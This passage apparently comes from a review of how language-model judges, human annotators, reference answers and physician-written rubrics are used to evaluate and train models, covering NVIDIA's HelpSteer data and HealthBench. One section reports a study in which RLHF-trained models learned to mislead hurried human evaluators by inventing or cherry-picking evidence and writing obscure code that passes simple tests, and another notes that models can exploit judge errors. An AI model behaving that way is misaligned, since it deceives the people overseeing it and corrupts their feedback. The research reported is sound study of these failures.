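Five of the six models then served as judges. In the pairwise test, they chose between a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question. They did this with no reference, with a reference they had written, or with the human one. The table shows their agreement with the annotators, measured by kappa. A judge "could answer" a question if the annotators had marked its own answer correct.

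| Judge | Could answer: no reference | Could answer: own | Could answer: human | Could not answer: no reference | Could not answer: own | Could not answer: human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi-4 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
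| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

Without a reference, every judge did much worse on questions it could not answer, and Phi-4 did no better than chance on them. Writing its own reference first helped a judge only on questions it could already answer, because on the others its reference was wrong. Each verdict was already the majority of five runs, so more runs would probably not have helped much.

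A judge's average agreement can hide this weakness. If chance agreement is 50%, GPT-4o's kappas of 0.78 and 0.30 correspond to agreement on 89% of pairs when it can answer the question and 65% when it cannot. Its overall agreement would then be about 87% on a test where it can answer nine questions in ten, but about 72% on one where it can answer only three in ten. A developer who validates a judge on easy questions would therefore overestimate its agreement on hard ones. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges from nine providers in *Reliability without Validity* and warned that developers often worsen the problem by reporting raw agreement.

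### A weak judge with an answer key

Krumdick and colleagues also had the judges grade single answers as correct or incorrect. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, reached a kappa of 0.63 when given the human reference. GPT-4o, a much stronger model, reached 0.47 without a reference and 0.52 when given its own answer as the reference. A second set of prompts gave almost identical results.

The small model's advantage largely disappeared in pairwise comparisons. Its F1 score, another measure of accuracy, was 0.85 with the human reference, while GPT-4o scored 0.82 with no reference and 0.86 with its own reference. Seeing a right answer beside a wrong one may give a strong judge some of the help that a reference would.

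These judges date from 2024, so their scores are weak evidence about current models. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026) ran a similar test with Claude Opus 5.5, using questions about perovskite solar cells. About 20% of the answers were correct.

| Judge | Kappa with reference | Kappa without | Share of answers it marked correct, without reference |
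|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.982 | 0.557 | 23% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.673 | 0.087 | 48% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.621 | 0.112 | 62% |

Both small models did better with the reference than Claude Opus 5.5 did without it. Claude's 23% looks close to the truth only because its errors partly cancelled out. It rejected 31% of the correct answers and accepted 11% of the wrong ones. The questions were about statistics computed from a body of research, which the judge could not check for itself. A more capable judge would have the same problem unless it had the data.

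### What a reference costs

A human label applies to one answer, but a reference, like a rubric, can be reused for every later answer to the same question. At Mercor's average pay and margin, an hour of expert time costs a client about $158, which would pay for one of the finance questions and its reference. The public *No Free Labels* dataset records a time for each human label, and the median in its first few dozen rows is 276, or about four and a half minutes if the unit is seconds. At the same rate, a label that takes five minutes would cost about $13.

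The table compares the cost of judging different numbers of answers to one question. The model judge's cost is based on Lee and colleagues' estimate of six cents per verdict.

| Answers to judge | One expert label each | Three expert labels each | One reference and a model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $13 | $39 | $158 |
| 12 | $158 | $473 | $158 |
| 100 | $1,313 | $3,938 | $164 |
| 1,000 | $13,125 | $39,375 | $218 |

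Writing a reference saves expert time after 12 answers, or after four if each answer would otherwise need three labels. The annotators also worked from a reference. Without one, they would probably have needed more time per answer, so the saving would have started sooner. But the model's verdicts are less accurate than the expert labels. Even with the human reference, GPT-4o's kappa for single answers was only 0.68.

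References can also be cheaper than this. Krumdick and colleagues found that GPT-4o's own references worked nearly as well as human-written ones if people had first checked they were correct. A 15-minute check would cost about $39. However, a judge given its own reference may favour its own answers more strongly.

The savings depend on collecting many answers to each question. Training runs and benchmarks often do this, but a typical Chatbot Arena question gets only two answers, so a reference would cost far more than the votes it replaced. A developer could also write references only for questions the judge is likely to get wrong, much as RLTHF sends only hard cases to people.

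### Wrong references and open-ended tasks

A slightly wrong reference answer can be worse than none. When Krumdick and colleagues supplied references with errors, the judges rejected many correct answers. A reference answer to an unrelated question did not have this effect, presumably because the judges could tell that it was irrelevant.

Judges sometimes overrule a reference. GPT-4o, for example, correctly accepted an answer despite a faulty reference that swapped the definitions of annuities and individual retirement accounts. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) treats such behaviour as a failure. It replaced references with conflicting ones and found that judges often followed their own knowledge despite instructions to grade against the reference. A judge that cannot answer the question has no good way to tell whether the reference or its own judgment is wrong, so checking the references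 beforehand is safer than relying on the judge to catch mistakes.

References are also less useful when a question has many good answers. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a judge checking 500 pairs had a balanced accuracy of 92% with a reference, 85% with relevant background knowledge instead, and 65% with neither. Balanced accuracy is the average of the judge's accuracy on right answers and on wrong ones. But when the judge was looking for errors in summaries, a reference summary led it to flag more correct sentences as errors, though the increase was statistically significant under only one of two scoring methods.

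*Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) found a similar contrast with newer judges. Its test set, LongJudgeBench, contains outputs averaging about 9,000 tokens, along with expert judgments of them. The table shows how often four of the judges matched the experts without a reference and with one.

| Judge | Is the final answer correct? | Which literature survey has better content? | Which medical review is more insightful? |
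|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40% → 80% | 28% → 17% | 56% → 58% |
| GPT-5.2 | 71% → 82% | 33% → 23% | 41% → 44% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 60% → 89% | 78% → 74% | 46% → 48% |
| GLM-5.1 | 62% → 82% | 75% → 62% | 51% → 44% |

References made all four judges better at checking final answers, and GPT-4o-mini with a reference beat GPT-5.2 without one. References also made all four worse at comparing the content of surveys, although this result comes from only 41 topics. A good survey can cover its subject in many ways, so similarity to the reference is a poor guide to quality.

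For one set of research reports, a rubric helped these judges more than a reference did. The rubric raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 47% to 71%, while the reference raised it to 56%. Rubrics made little difference when the task was to check a final answer, because the judge mainly needed the correct answer.

### Marking real students' work

A judge that has the right answer can still misjudge the reasoning. In *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) collected 224 high-school students' answers to 14 exam problems on topics such as trigonometry and derivatives. Four models marked each answer using a reference solution and a rubric that assigned points to each step. The same models then marked 224 answers to the same problems, written by language models imitating students.

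| Judge | Exact score, students' answers | Off by 2 points or more, students' answers | Exact score, models' answers | Off by 2 points or more, models' answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 37.9% | 26.3% | 57.8% | 17.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.7% | 28.7% | 67.6% | 12.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.9% | 41.1% | 51.6% | 26.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25.9% | 48.7% | 37.4% | 43.4% |

When a second person marked 50 of the students' answers, 82% of the scores matched the first expert's exactly and none differed by two points or more. So the rubric was clear enough for people to apply consistently, although the two markers may have shared conventions that it did not state.

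Mao and colleagues examined the 64 answers on which Gemini 3 Pro was off by at least two points. In 26 of them, the main problem was how heavily to penalise an error, and Gemini often gave partial credit for reasoning that wasn't there. In another 20, it was too lenient about gaps in the logic. The remaining 18 involved skipped steps or unusual formatting.

Language models can solve most high-school problems, so the mathematics was probably not the difficulty. The researchers found that students' mistakes were more varied than models' and harder for a language model to predict. Rewriting the answers in a different style did not close the gap.

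Preference data usually compares answers written by models, so the last two columns are more relevant to it. They show serious errors in 13% to 43% of cases, even with a reference and a rubric. The figures for students' answers matter more for an AI tutor, or for a judge tested only on models' answers but used on people's work.

### People approve persuasive wrong answers

Human judges have similar trouble when they lack the time or knowledge to check an answer. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training a model to win approval makes this worse.

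In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The researchers hired 35 people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, to decide within three minutes which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could write and run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

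The researchers trained small models of about 7 billion parameters each, using three rewards. For the reading task, they used two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, where there was too little human data, they rewarded the model if its program passed the two simplest tests available. This imitated the evaluators, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

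The table compares the evaluators' verdicts on 250 questions per task before and after training. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both times.

| Task and reward | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers they approved |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
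| Programming, two simplest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

Training raised approval by 6 to 14 points but barely improved correctness. In the first row, evaluators did worse than chance after training. They also became more confident in their wrong verdicts. Although nobody had told the models to mislead anyone, they had learned to select evidence from the passage or invent it, and to write programs that were harder to read but passed the evaluators' simple tests.

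Much of this error was a shared bias, which more labels of the same kind would not have removed. More time might have helped. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which most people would need around 15 minutes to read, but evaluators had only three minutes. Evaluators earned $3 for each correct verdict, so a careful reading would have cost about $15 at the same rate. The correct answers came from groups of three to five people working without a time limit.

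The result therefore applies most clearly to hurried judges. The models were also small, and the programming reward only approximated human approval, although it agreed with the evaluators nearly as well as they agreed with each other.

In *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, Kranti and Vajjala (2026) tested model judges in three languages and found that they tended to accept wrong answers when they had no reference answer. Giving the judges a reference reversed up to 85% of their verdicts in some settings, and the changes generally brought them closer to agreement with human annotators. Kranti and Vajjala did not train a model against these judges.

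### Judging citations without the sources

Some answers are hard to judge because the judge lacks the evidence. Even an expert may need to open a cited paper to know whether it supports the claim. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) studied 12,249 comparisons from SciArena, in which 102 researchers had chosen between two answers with citations to a scientific question. The researchers could consult the cited sources. Four model judges then compared the same pairs, but saw only the text of the answers.

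They used a statistical model based on Bradley–Terry to separate the effect of citations from that of length and content. People slightly preferred answers that drew on a wider range of sources. An increase of one standard deviation in that range raised an answer's chance of winning by 1.8 percentage points. For the model judges (Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3-30B and Skywork-Critic-70B), it raised the chance by 5.2 to 7.5 points, even though they had no means of checking the citations.

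Each standard deviation increase in an answer's total number of citations made people 3.5 points less likely to choose it. Among the model judges, Skywork penalised extra citations by 12.8 points, while the effects for Gemma and Qwen were not statistically significant. Replacing people with one of these models would therefore change how citations affect the preference labels, and the change would depend on the model.

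The study does not show that missing sources caused the difference, because the people and models differed in many other ways. It also did not measure whether the citations supported the claims, or how often the researchers opened them. Isolating the effect of access would require giving the same judges the sources for some pairs and withholding them for others.

Providing the sources may not be enough either. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) cites research in which model judges accepted claims that the passage they were given did not support. Its own test gives judges a deliberately incomplete record and scores the reason for each objection, because a judge can easily flag the right document for the wrong reason. A plain preference label would count that verdict as correct.

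## Ratings, preferences and strength of preference in NVIDIA's HelpSteer data

It is hard to tell whether ratings or pairwise comparisons make better training data, because most datasets contain only one of them and also differ in their prompts, answers and judges. In 2024 NVIDIA removed most of these differences by having the same people rate and compare the same answers.

### Five ratings for each answer

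For *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), annotators rated two answers to each of 10,681 prompts. They scored each answer from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The last two describe style, so a 4 on either is not necessarily better than a 2. Most of the prompts came from ShareGPT, where people share their ChatGPT conversations. The researchers removed prompts that involved code or languages other than English, because the annotators could not be expected to know them.

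At least three annotators rated each answer, and two more rated it if the helpfulness ratings differed by more than two points. Each annotator rated both answers to a prompt in turn, which made the two sets of ratings easier to compare.

The table shows agreement measured by a version of kappa that penalises disagreements by their squared distance, so ratings of 0 and 4 count as 16 times the disagreement of ratings of 0 and 1.

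| Quality | Initial ratings | After improvements | Final data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Helpfulness | 0.47 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Verbosity | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Complexity | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| Coherence | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.43 |

The improvements included clearer guidelines, human reviews and the removal of unreliable annotators. The researchers kept only the three ratings of each answer that were closest together. They left about 10% of the samples out of the final data because the helpfulness ratings still differed by more than two points.

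Part of the rise in agreement comes automatically from keeping the three closest of five ratings. If five people answered a yes-or-no question by tossing coins, at least three would always give the same answer, so keeping the closest three would produce perfect agreement. The effect is weaker on a five-point scale, but it still makes the final agreement of 0.79 for helpfulness a poor guide to how well a new group of annotators would agree.

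Filtering was also expensive. The final data has about 64,000 sets of ratings, and the researchers discarded roughly half of what they collected, so they collected about 128,000. If each set took five minutes and cost the client $75 an hour, the total would be about $800,000, or $75 per pair of answers.

The additional qualities added less new information than you might expect from how many there were. Correctness had a correlation of 0.94 with helpfulness, and coherence averaged 3.64 out of 4, so most answers were hard to tell apart by their coherence scores. When most scores are high, the agreement expected by chance also rises, which helps explain the low kappa for coherence.

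### A choice, its strength and a reason

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) released the annotators' preferences in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, a few months after the ratings. After rating both answers, annotators marked one as "slightly better", "better" or "much better" than the other and wrote a reason. They could reject both answers as invalid but could not declare a tie, because the researchers wanted them to look closely at small differences.

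The guidelines defined each level. "Slightly better" was for minor differences or matters of taste, while "much better" applied if, for example, only one answer was correct.

The researchers scored the three levels of preference as 1, 2 and 3, with a minus sign if the annotator preferred the first answer. For each pair, they averaged the three scores closest to each other and rounded the result. Annotators had to choose one answer, but the rounded average could still be 0, a tie, for example when two slightly preferred one answer and a third slightly preferred the other. Ties occurred in 22% of pairs. Some annotators also wrote that the two answers were equally good.

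Dropping the ties and the pairs with wide disagreement left 7,118 pairs. Kappa was 0.489 for the raw choices and 0.878 for the final ones, but part of that increase is again an automatic result of the filtering.

The choices mostly matched the ratings, with a correlation of 0.90 between the strength of preference and the difference in helpfulness. This may be partly because annotators gave both labels in the same task and wanted to be consistent. But when two answers had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases, so direct comparison revealed differences too small to show up on the five-point scale.

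### Three ways to train on the labels

Wang and colleagues compared three main ways to train a reward model. In the formulas below, d is the better answer's score minus the worse answer's score, and m is the strength of preference from 1 to 3.

- **Regression** learns to predict the rating of each answer: loss = (score − rating)²
- **Plain Bradley–Terry** learns which answer won: loss = log(1 + exp(−d))
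- **Scaled Bradley–Terry** also uses the strength: loss = m × log(1 + exp(−d))

Suppose annotators rate the helpfulness of the two answers about bleach as 1 for A and 3 for B, and mark B as "better", so m is 2. The table shows the loss for three possible predictions. The regression loss is the sum of the losses for the two answers.

| Predicted scores | Regression | Plain Bradley–Terry | Scaled Bradley–Terry |
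|---|---|---|---|
| A 1.5, B 2.5 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.63 |
| A 2.5, B 1.5 (wrong order) | 4.50 | 1.31 | 2.63 |
| A 3.5, B 4.5 (both too high) | 8.50 | 0.31 | 0.63 |

Regression penalises the last prediction most because both scores are far from the ratings. Neither Bradley–Terry loss changes between the first and last rows, because the gap between the two scores is the same. Regression scores are therefore meaningful on their own, and a developer can use them to discard every answer that scores below 2. A Bradley–Terry score is only meaningful when compared with the scores of other answers to the same prompt.

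Scaling has the same effect as showing the model a "better" pair twice and a "much better" pair three times. It makes strong preferences count for more without specifying how far apart the scores should be. Wang and colleagues argue that this also reduces the effect of labelling mistakes, which are more common when the preference is slight.

They also tested the loss Meta used for Llama 2, which subtracts a margin m from the predicted gap d: log(1 + exp(m − d)). In the first row, this loss is 1.31 even though the order is right, because the predicted gap is smaller than the margin, so training would keep pushing the scores apart.

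### Results on the same answers

The researchers trained every reward model from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct and tested each one on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs in which one answer is known to be better. The score is the average accuracy over four categories.

| Labels | Training method | RewardBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings of all five qualities | regression | 92.4 |
| Ratings of helpfulness | regression | 93.0 |
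| Preferences | plain Bradley–Terry | 91.5 |
| Preferences with strength | Bradley–Terry with margin | 91.5 |
| Preferences with strength | scaled Bradley–Terry | 92.7 |
| Ratings of helpfulness, then preferences with strength | regression, then scaled Bradley–Terry | 93.7 |

Ratings and preferences did about equally well, as long as training made good use of the strength labels. Rating more qualities did not help, even though the researchers chose the weights of the five qualities to maximise the score on this same test.

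Using both kinds of label worked best. Replacing the preferences in the last row with pairs derived from the ratings gave a score of only 92.9, so the preferences seem to have added information the ratings lacked. An adjustment to the combined model raised its score to 94.1, the highest on the public leaderboard on 1 October 2024.

These differences are small. A score near 93% on 2,985 pairs has a sampling error of about half a point, and the researchers picked the best saved version of each model by its RewardBench score. The regression models also had more training data because they could learn from pairs with tied preferences. They had roughly 10,100 pairs of answers, compared with 6,766 for the Bradley–Terry models.

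Filtering appeared to help. The combined model's score fell from 93.7 to 92.7 when the researchers kept the pairs on which annotators disagreed widely, and to 92.3 when they also used every annotation instead of the closest three. But RewardBench has a single right answer for each pair, so it cannot show whether filtering discarded legitimate differences in taste.

Training on the annotators' written reasons did not improve results. A model trained to write a comparison before its verdict scored 88.1, while one trained to give only the verdict scored 90.0. The reasons were more useful for checking what annotators cared about. According to a language model's classification, 61% of them discussed correctness and 24% discussed length.

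In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (May 2025), Wang, Zeng and colleagues considered RewardBench no longer relevant for the best reward models, some of which scored above 95%. In some of its mathematics questions, the formatting revealed the right answer. GPT-4 had also chosen the "better" answer in some pairs, which favoured reward models trained on its judgments.

The model that had scored 94.1 was right only 70.7% of the time on RM-Bench, a newer test. On the hard part, where the worse answer is longer or has more formatting, it was right 48.0% of the time, slightly below chance.

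### Specialists for science, code and other languages

HelpSteer3-Preference added the kinds of questions that HelpSteer2 left out. Its pairs were judged by more than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions, and three to five of them rated each pair on the same strength scale. They could search the internet but not use language models.

| Subset | Pairs | Extra requirement for annotators | Kappa after filtering |
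|---|---|---|---|
| General | 18,638 | none | 0.896 |
| Science, technology, engineering and mathematics | 4,918 | a relevant degree | 0.894 |
| Code | 8,857 | work experience in software engineering | 0.897 |
| Other languages | 8,063 | fluency in the language | 0.857 |

Specialists in science and code agreed as closely on their subjects as generalists did on general questions. This is encouraging, but it does not measure the benefit of hiring specialists, because generalists did not label the same pairs. The researchers also kept only the three closest annotations, as they had before.

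As with coherence, kappa falls when the labels are bunched together. This may explain the lower kappa for other languages, rather than more disagreement among those annotators, who tended to choose "slightly better" while the other groups more often chose "better". Multiplying 1 minus kappa by the variance of the final labels gives a rough measure of disagreement in scale points, which is nearly the same for general questions (0.43) and other languages (0.41).

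Wang and colleagues suggest two reasons for the milder verdicts. A different company, Translated, supplied the language annotators and may have trained them differently from Scale AI, which supplied the rest. The prompts were also older and possibly easier, so the answers may have differed less. If the first explanation is right, "better" meant different things to different groups, and the scaled loss would give the Scale AI pairs more weight only because those annotators used stronger words.

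Specialist labels also reflect the specialists' instructions. A reward model trained on the code labels alone scored just 54.8% on the coding part of JudgeBench, which tests only whether a judge can recognise correct answers. The annotators had considered comments and coding style as well as correctness.

### Predicting many people's views from a few

NVIDIA averaged the closest labels and discarded the outliers, which makes sense if the outliers are mistakes. If they reflect real disagreement, a developer may instead want to know how opinion is distributed in a larger population.

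In *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation*, Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues (2025) tested how well a few people's answers predict the distribution of other people's answers. They had 39 Thai crowdworkers use an 11-point scale to answer 1,020 questions about social attitudes, such as how comfortable they felt discussing politics at family gatherings. They then used answers from up to 18 people to predict the distribution of answers from 19 others.

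The researchers compared two methods. The simpler one averaged the answers and pulled the result towards the typical distribution for the whole set of questions. The other was a small neural network trained on questions for which both groups' answers were known. To test coarser scales, they merged the 11 points into five or two.

| Scale | People the network needed to match the simple average |
|---|---|
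| 2 points | about 17 instead of 18 |
| 5 points | 44% fewer |
| 11 points | 54% fewer |

The network's advantage over averaging grows on a finer scale because averaging ignores more of the information. To predict how many people would answer 3 or less, averaging uses only whether each person answered 3 or less, so a 0 and a 3 count the same. The network can learn that one person is usually harsh, and that a 3 from this person suggests higher scores from everyone else. With only two possible answers, the network can learn little beyond how each person voted.

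The saving was smaller when the network had to predict what share of people favour one side, a task closer to reward model training. It then needed 29% fewer people on the five-point scale and 36% fewer on the 11-point scale.

Training the network also requires extra labels. In Kagrecha and colleagues' example, using the network reduces the labels needed per question from 20 to 14, but training it requires 20 labels on each of 1,000 training questions. For 10,000 questions, this reduces the total from 200,000 labels to 160,000. Below about 3,300 questions, the simple average would require fewer labels.

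The method would be hard to apply to HelpSteer2 because its roughly 1,000 annotators rarely labelled the same answers, whereas every Thai crowdworker answered every question. The researchers did not test the network with missing answers or on judgments of AI systems. They also warn that people may not use every point on a very fine scale. For example, they may answer a 100-point scale only in steps of five or ten.

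### Asking a model judge fifty times

People rarely judge the same pair of answers repeatedly, but a model can. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) gave two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, 29 tasks with two good answers each. Each model compared every pair 50 times and separately scored each answer 50 times, from 1 to 10.

On average, 13.6% of a judge's comparisons went against its own most common verdict for the same pair of answers. The figure was above 20% for 28% of the tasks and reached 56% on one reasoning task, where a tie was a possible verdict. The order of the answers varied between trials, so some of these reversals may reflect order bias rather than random error.

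The difference was much less clear in the separate scores. The average gap between two answers was 0.19 points with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and 0.36 with GPT-4.1-mini, and neither judge scored one set of answers significantly higher than the other. Yagubyan concludes that asking for a winner can make a negligible difference look decisive.

The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds, because the significance test checked only whether GPT-4o's answers scored higher overall than GPT-4o-mini's. It could miss real differences if each model did better on some tasks. Repeated scores for the same answer typically varied by about 0.6 points, so with 50 scores per answer, a gap of 0.36 on a single task is about three standard errors. Some of the small gaps were therefore probably real, although a single comparison would be weak evidence for them.

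Repeating the comparison helped, with diminishing returns. A single comparison matched the majority verdict from all 50 trials 86.6% of the time. Reaching 95% took 11 comparisons on average, and on the less stable tasks even 50 were not enough.

Repeating a judgment also does not remove the judge's biases. The two models' majority verdicts matched on only 22 of the 29 tasks, and rewording the instructions changed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases. Both judges came from one company, and the answers were deliberately close in quality, so these rates may not apply to other judges or to easier comparisons.

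### When a finer scale helps

A finer scale adds information if judges can tell its levels apart consistently and the training method uses the difference. It adds noise if a judge's scores for the same answer vary by more than the gap between levels. For example, suppose two answers' true scores differ by 0.36 points, and each observed score has normally distributed random error with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. One score per answer would put them in the right order about 66% of the time, while averaging 11 scores per answer would do so about 92% of the time. A ten-point scale can therefore be useful when scores are averaged, even if single scores are unreliable.

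Averaging does not help if judges understand the levels differently, as the two companies' annotators may have. Written definitions like those in HelpSteer2-Preference can reduce this problem, and developers can check for it by having both groups judge the same pairs.

Developers can also have judges label a small sample twice before choosing a scale. If a judge often changes a 7 to an 8 but rarely changes "better" to "worse", a single choice between responses is more reliable than a single score. When in doubt, collecting finer labels is safer because developers can merge levels later, just as they can combine separate helpfulness and safety labels.

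## Physician-written rubrics applied by a model in HealthBench

NVIDIA's annotators scored every answer on the same five qualities, but HealthBench, a test of medical chatbots that Arora and colleagues at OpenAI released in 2025, has a separate rubric for each conversation. Physicians wrote the criteria, and a language model checks which ones an answer meets. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, the test has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 unique criteria, about ten per conversation, and 262 physicians who have practised in 60 countries helped build it.

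The conversations in HealthBench imitate patients and clinicians talking to a chatbot. Models generated some, and others came from people trying to make a chatbot fail. The rubric criteria range from medical accuracy to tone. A rubric can list what a particular patient needs to hear, whereas OpenAI's rules for refusals apply to every request of a given kind.

### How an answer gets its score

Criteria that describe a fault have negative points, so an answer that meets one loses points. The judge marks each criterion as met or not met without seeing the points. A program then computes the score with a formula that Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) also use in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*:

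score = points of all criteria met / total of the positive points available

Suppose a user has had crushing chest pain for 20 minutes and asks what to do. Answer A says this could be a heart attack and tells the user to rest for 15 minutes, then call an ambulance if the pain hasn't passed. Answer B also mentions a heart attack and warns the user not to drive, but doesn't mention an ambulance. The rubric for this example is invented.

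| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to call an ambulance | 10 | met | not met |
| Explains that this could be a heart attack | 5 | met | met |
| Warns the user not to drive | 5 | not met | met |
| Suggests waiting to see if the pain passes | −8 | met | not met |
| **Score** | out of 20 | 7 (35%) | 10 (50%) |

Without the negative criterion, A would score 75%. An answer that only recommended waiting would score −40%.

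These verdicts also produce a pairwise preference, since B has the higher score. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the verdicts can't be recovered from the preference. Someone who knows only that B won can't tell that B left out the ambulance, because many combinations of verdicts would give B the win. A developer who has the verdicts can also change the points later without having the answers judged again. For example, if calling an ambulance were worth 14 points, A would win by 11 to 10. However, the verdicts cover only what the rubric mentions, and a person comparing whole answers may notice something else.

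### Agreement with physicians

OpenAI tested its model judge by having physicians mark some of the same criteria. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed the resulting 60,896 verdicts in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*. The verdicts cover 29,511 cases, each a combination of a conversation, an answer and a criterion. Usually two physicians marked each case.

GPT-4.1, the judge OpenAI chose, had a macro F1 score of 0.709, a measure that gives equal weight to "met" and "not met". Physicians marked 77% of the criteria as met, so a judge that always chose "met" would match 77% of their verdicts but have a macro F1 of about 0.44.

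Agreement between GPT-4.1 and physicians ranged from 55% to 75%, as did agreement among physicians. Physician agreement is a modest standard, because the physicians were split on 22.5% of cases and, with so many criteria met, two physicians would match about 65% of the time by chance. These figures give a kappa of roughly 0.37.

*JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of the test, offers a small independent check. On 52 cases that also appear in OpenAI's data, its English-language model judges scored an F1 of about 0.67 against the physicians, slightly below the 0.73 the physicians scored against each other.

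All of OpenAI's physician verdicts concern 34 criteria that recur across many conversations, so the verdicts are weaker evidence about the tens of thousands of criteria that were each written for a single conversation. Those criteria may be easier to apply if they name a specific fact, or harder if they require specialist knowledge.

Borgohain and Mariathas also looked for the causes of disagreement. Differences in physicians' strictness explained 2.4% of the variance in the verdicts, differences between criteria explained 15.8%, and the remaining 81.8% was specific to the case. Removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points, so stricter screening would have helped little.

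Missing context mattered more. The odds of disagreement were about 2.5 times as high when a conversation lacked information or was ambiguously worded as when it was clear. Real medical uncertainty had no such effect. Test designers could therefore reduce disagreement somewhat by adding missing details to the conversations, although missing or ambiguous information explained only about 3% of the variance.

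### What the physicians' time buys

As with reference answers, the expert's work on a rubric is a fixed cost. Suppose a physician at Mercor's average pay takes an hour to write ten criteria for a conversation. With Mercor's margin, the client pays about $158 per conversation, or roughly $790,000 for all 5,000. If physicians instead judged the answers directly and spent ten minutes on each, testing one model would cost about $131,000. The rubrics would be cheaper once seven models had been tested.

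The model judge adds very little to the cost. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) paid between $1.83 and $20.48 for about 5,000 verdicts from three inexpensive language models. At those rates, grading one model's answers on all of HealthBench would cost $18 to $199, though longer conversations would cost more.

OpenAI spent more physician time per example on its next health test, *HealthBench Professional*, released in April 2026. The test contains conversations that physicians wrote with ChatGPT for Clinicians, covering consultations, documentation and medical research. Three or more physicians wrote and revised each rubric over three phases. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* that GPT-5.4 outperformed physicians on this test, even when the physicians had unlimited time and web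 access.

### Rubrics as a training reward

A rubric can also provide the reward during training, where the savings are larger. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Rubrics as Rewards* on about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science prompts. Few human-written rubrics existed for such questions, so GPT-4o and o3-mini wrote them from reference answers, averaging 7.5 criteria per prompt, and labelled each criterion essential, important, optional or a pitfall.

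During training, a small model called Qwen2.5-7B wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and GPT-4o-mini judged them. The training method rewards answers that score above the average for their group of 16. The researchers tried two ways of combining the criteria:

- **Explicit aggregation:** the judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and a program adds up the weights of those it meets and divides by the total. An essential criterion counts 1.0, an important one 0.7, an optional one 0.3 and a pitfall 0.9.
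- **Implicit aggregation:** the judge reads the whole rubric, including the labels, and gives the answer a single rating from 1 to 10.

Unlike HealthBench, explicit aggregation gives an answer credit for avoiding a pitfall. With the points in the chest-pain example, answer A would score 15 out of 28 (54%), answer B would score 18 (64%), and an empty answer would score 8 (29%) because it doesn't suggest waiting. A and B are still three points apart, so the choice of formula matters little when training compares only answers to the same prompt.

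Implicit aggregation worked better overall, but it loses some of the rubric's transparency because the judge weighs the criteria itself and outputs only the result. A fixed list of general criteria, such as "the response is concise", did worse than rubrics written for each prompt.

Gunjal and colleagues report relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. The baseline was a judge that rated answers from 1 to 10 without a rubric. A relative gain of 31% would raise a score of 25% to about 33%.

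A further experiment shows where the gain came from. The researchers trained models on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested them on 1,000 others.

| What the judge saw besides the prompt and answer | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric that physicians wrote | 34.8% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

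A reference answer alone accounted for about two thirds of the improvement from the first row to the last. Training a model to imitate the expert answers gave only 20.4%, so the answers were more useful when given to the judge than as examples to copy.

GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and testing on HealthBench, so a model that learned to exploit the judge's errors during training would also have scored higher on the test. The GPQA-Diamond gain is smaller but more trustworthy, because those questions have known answers.

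### Who should write the criteria

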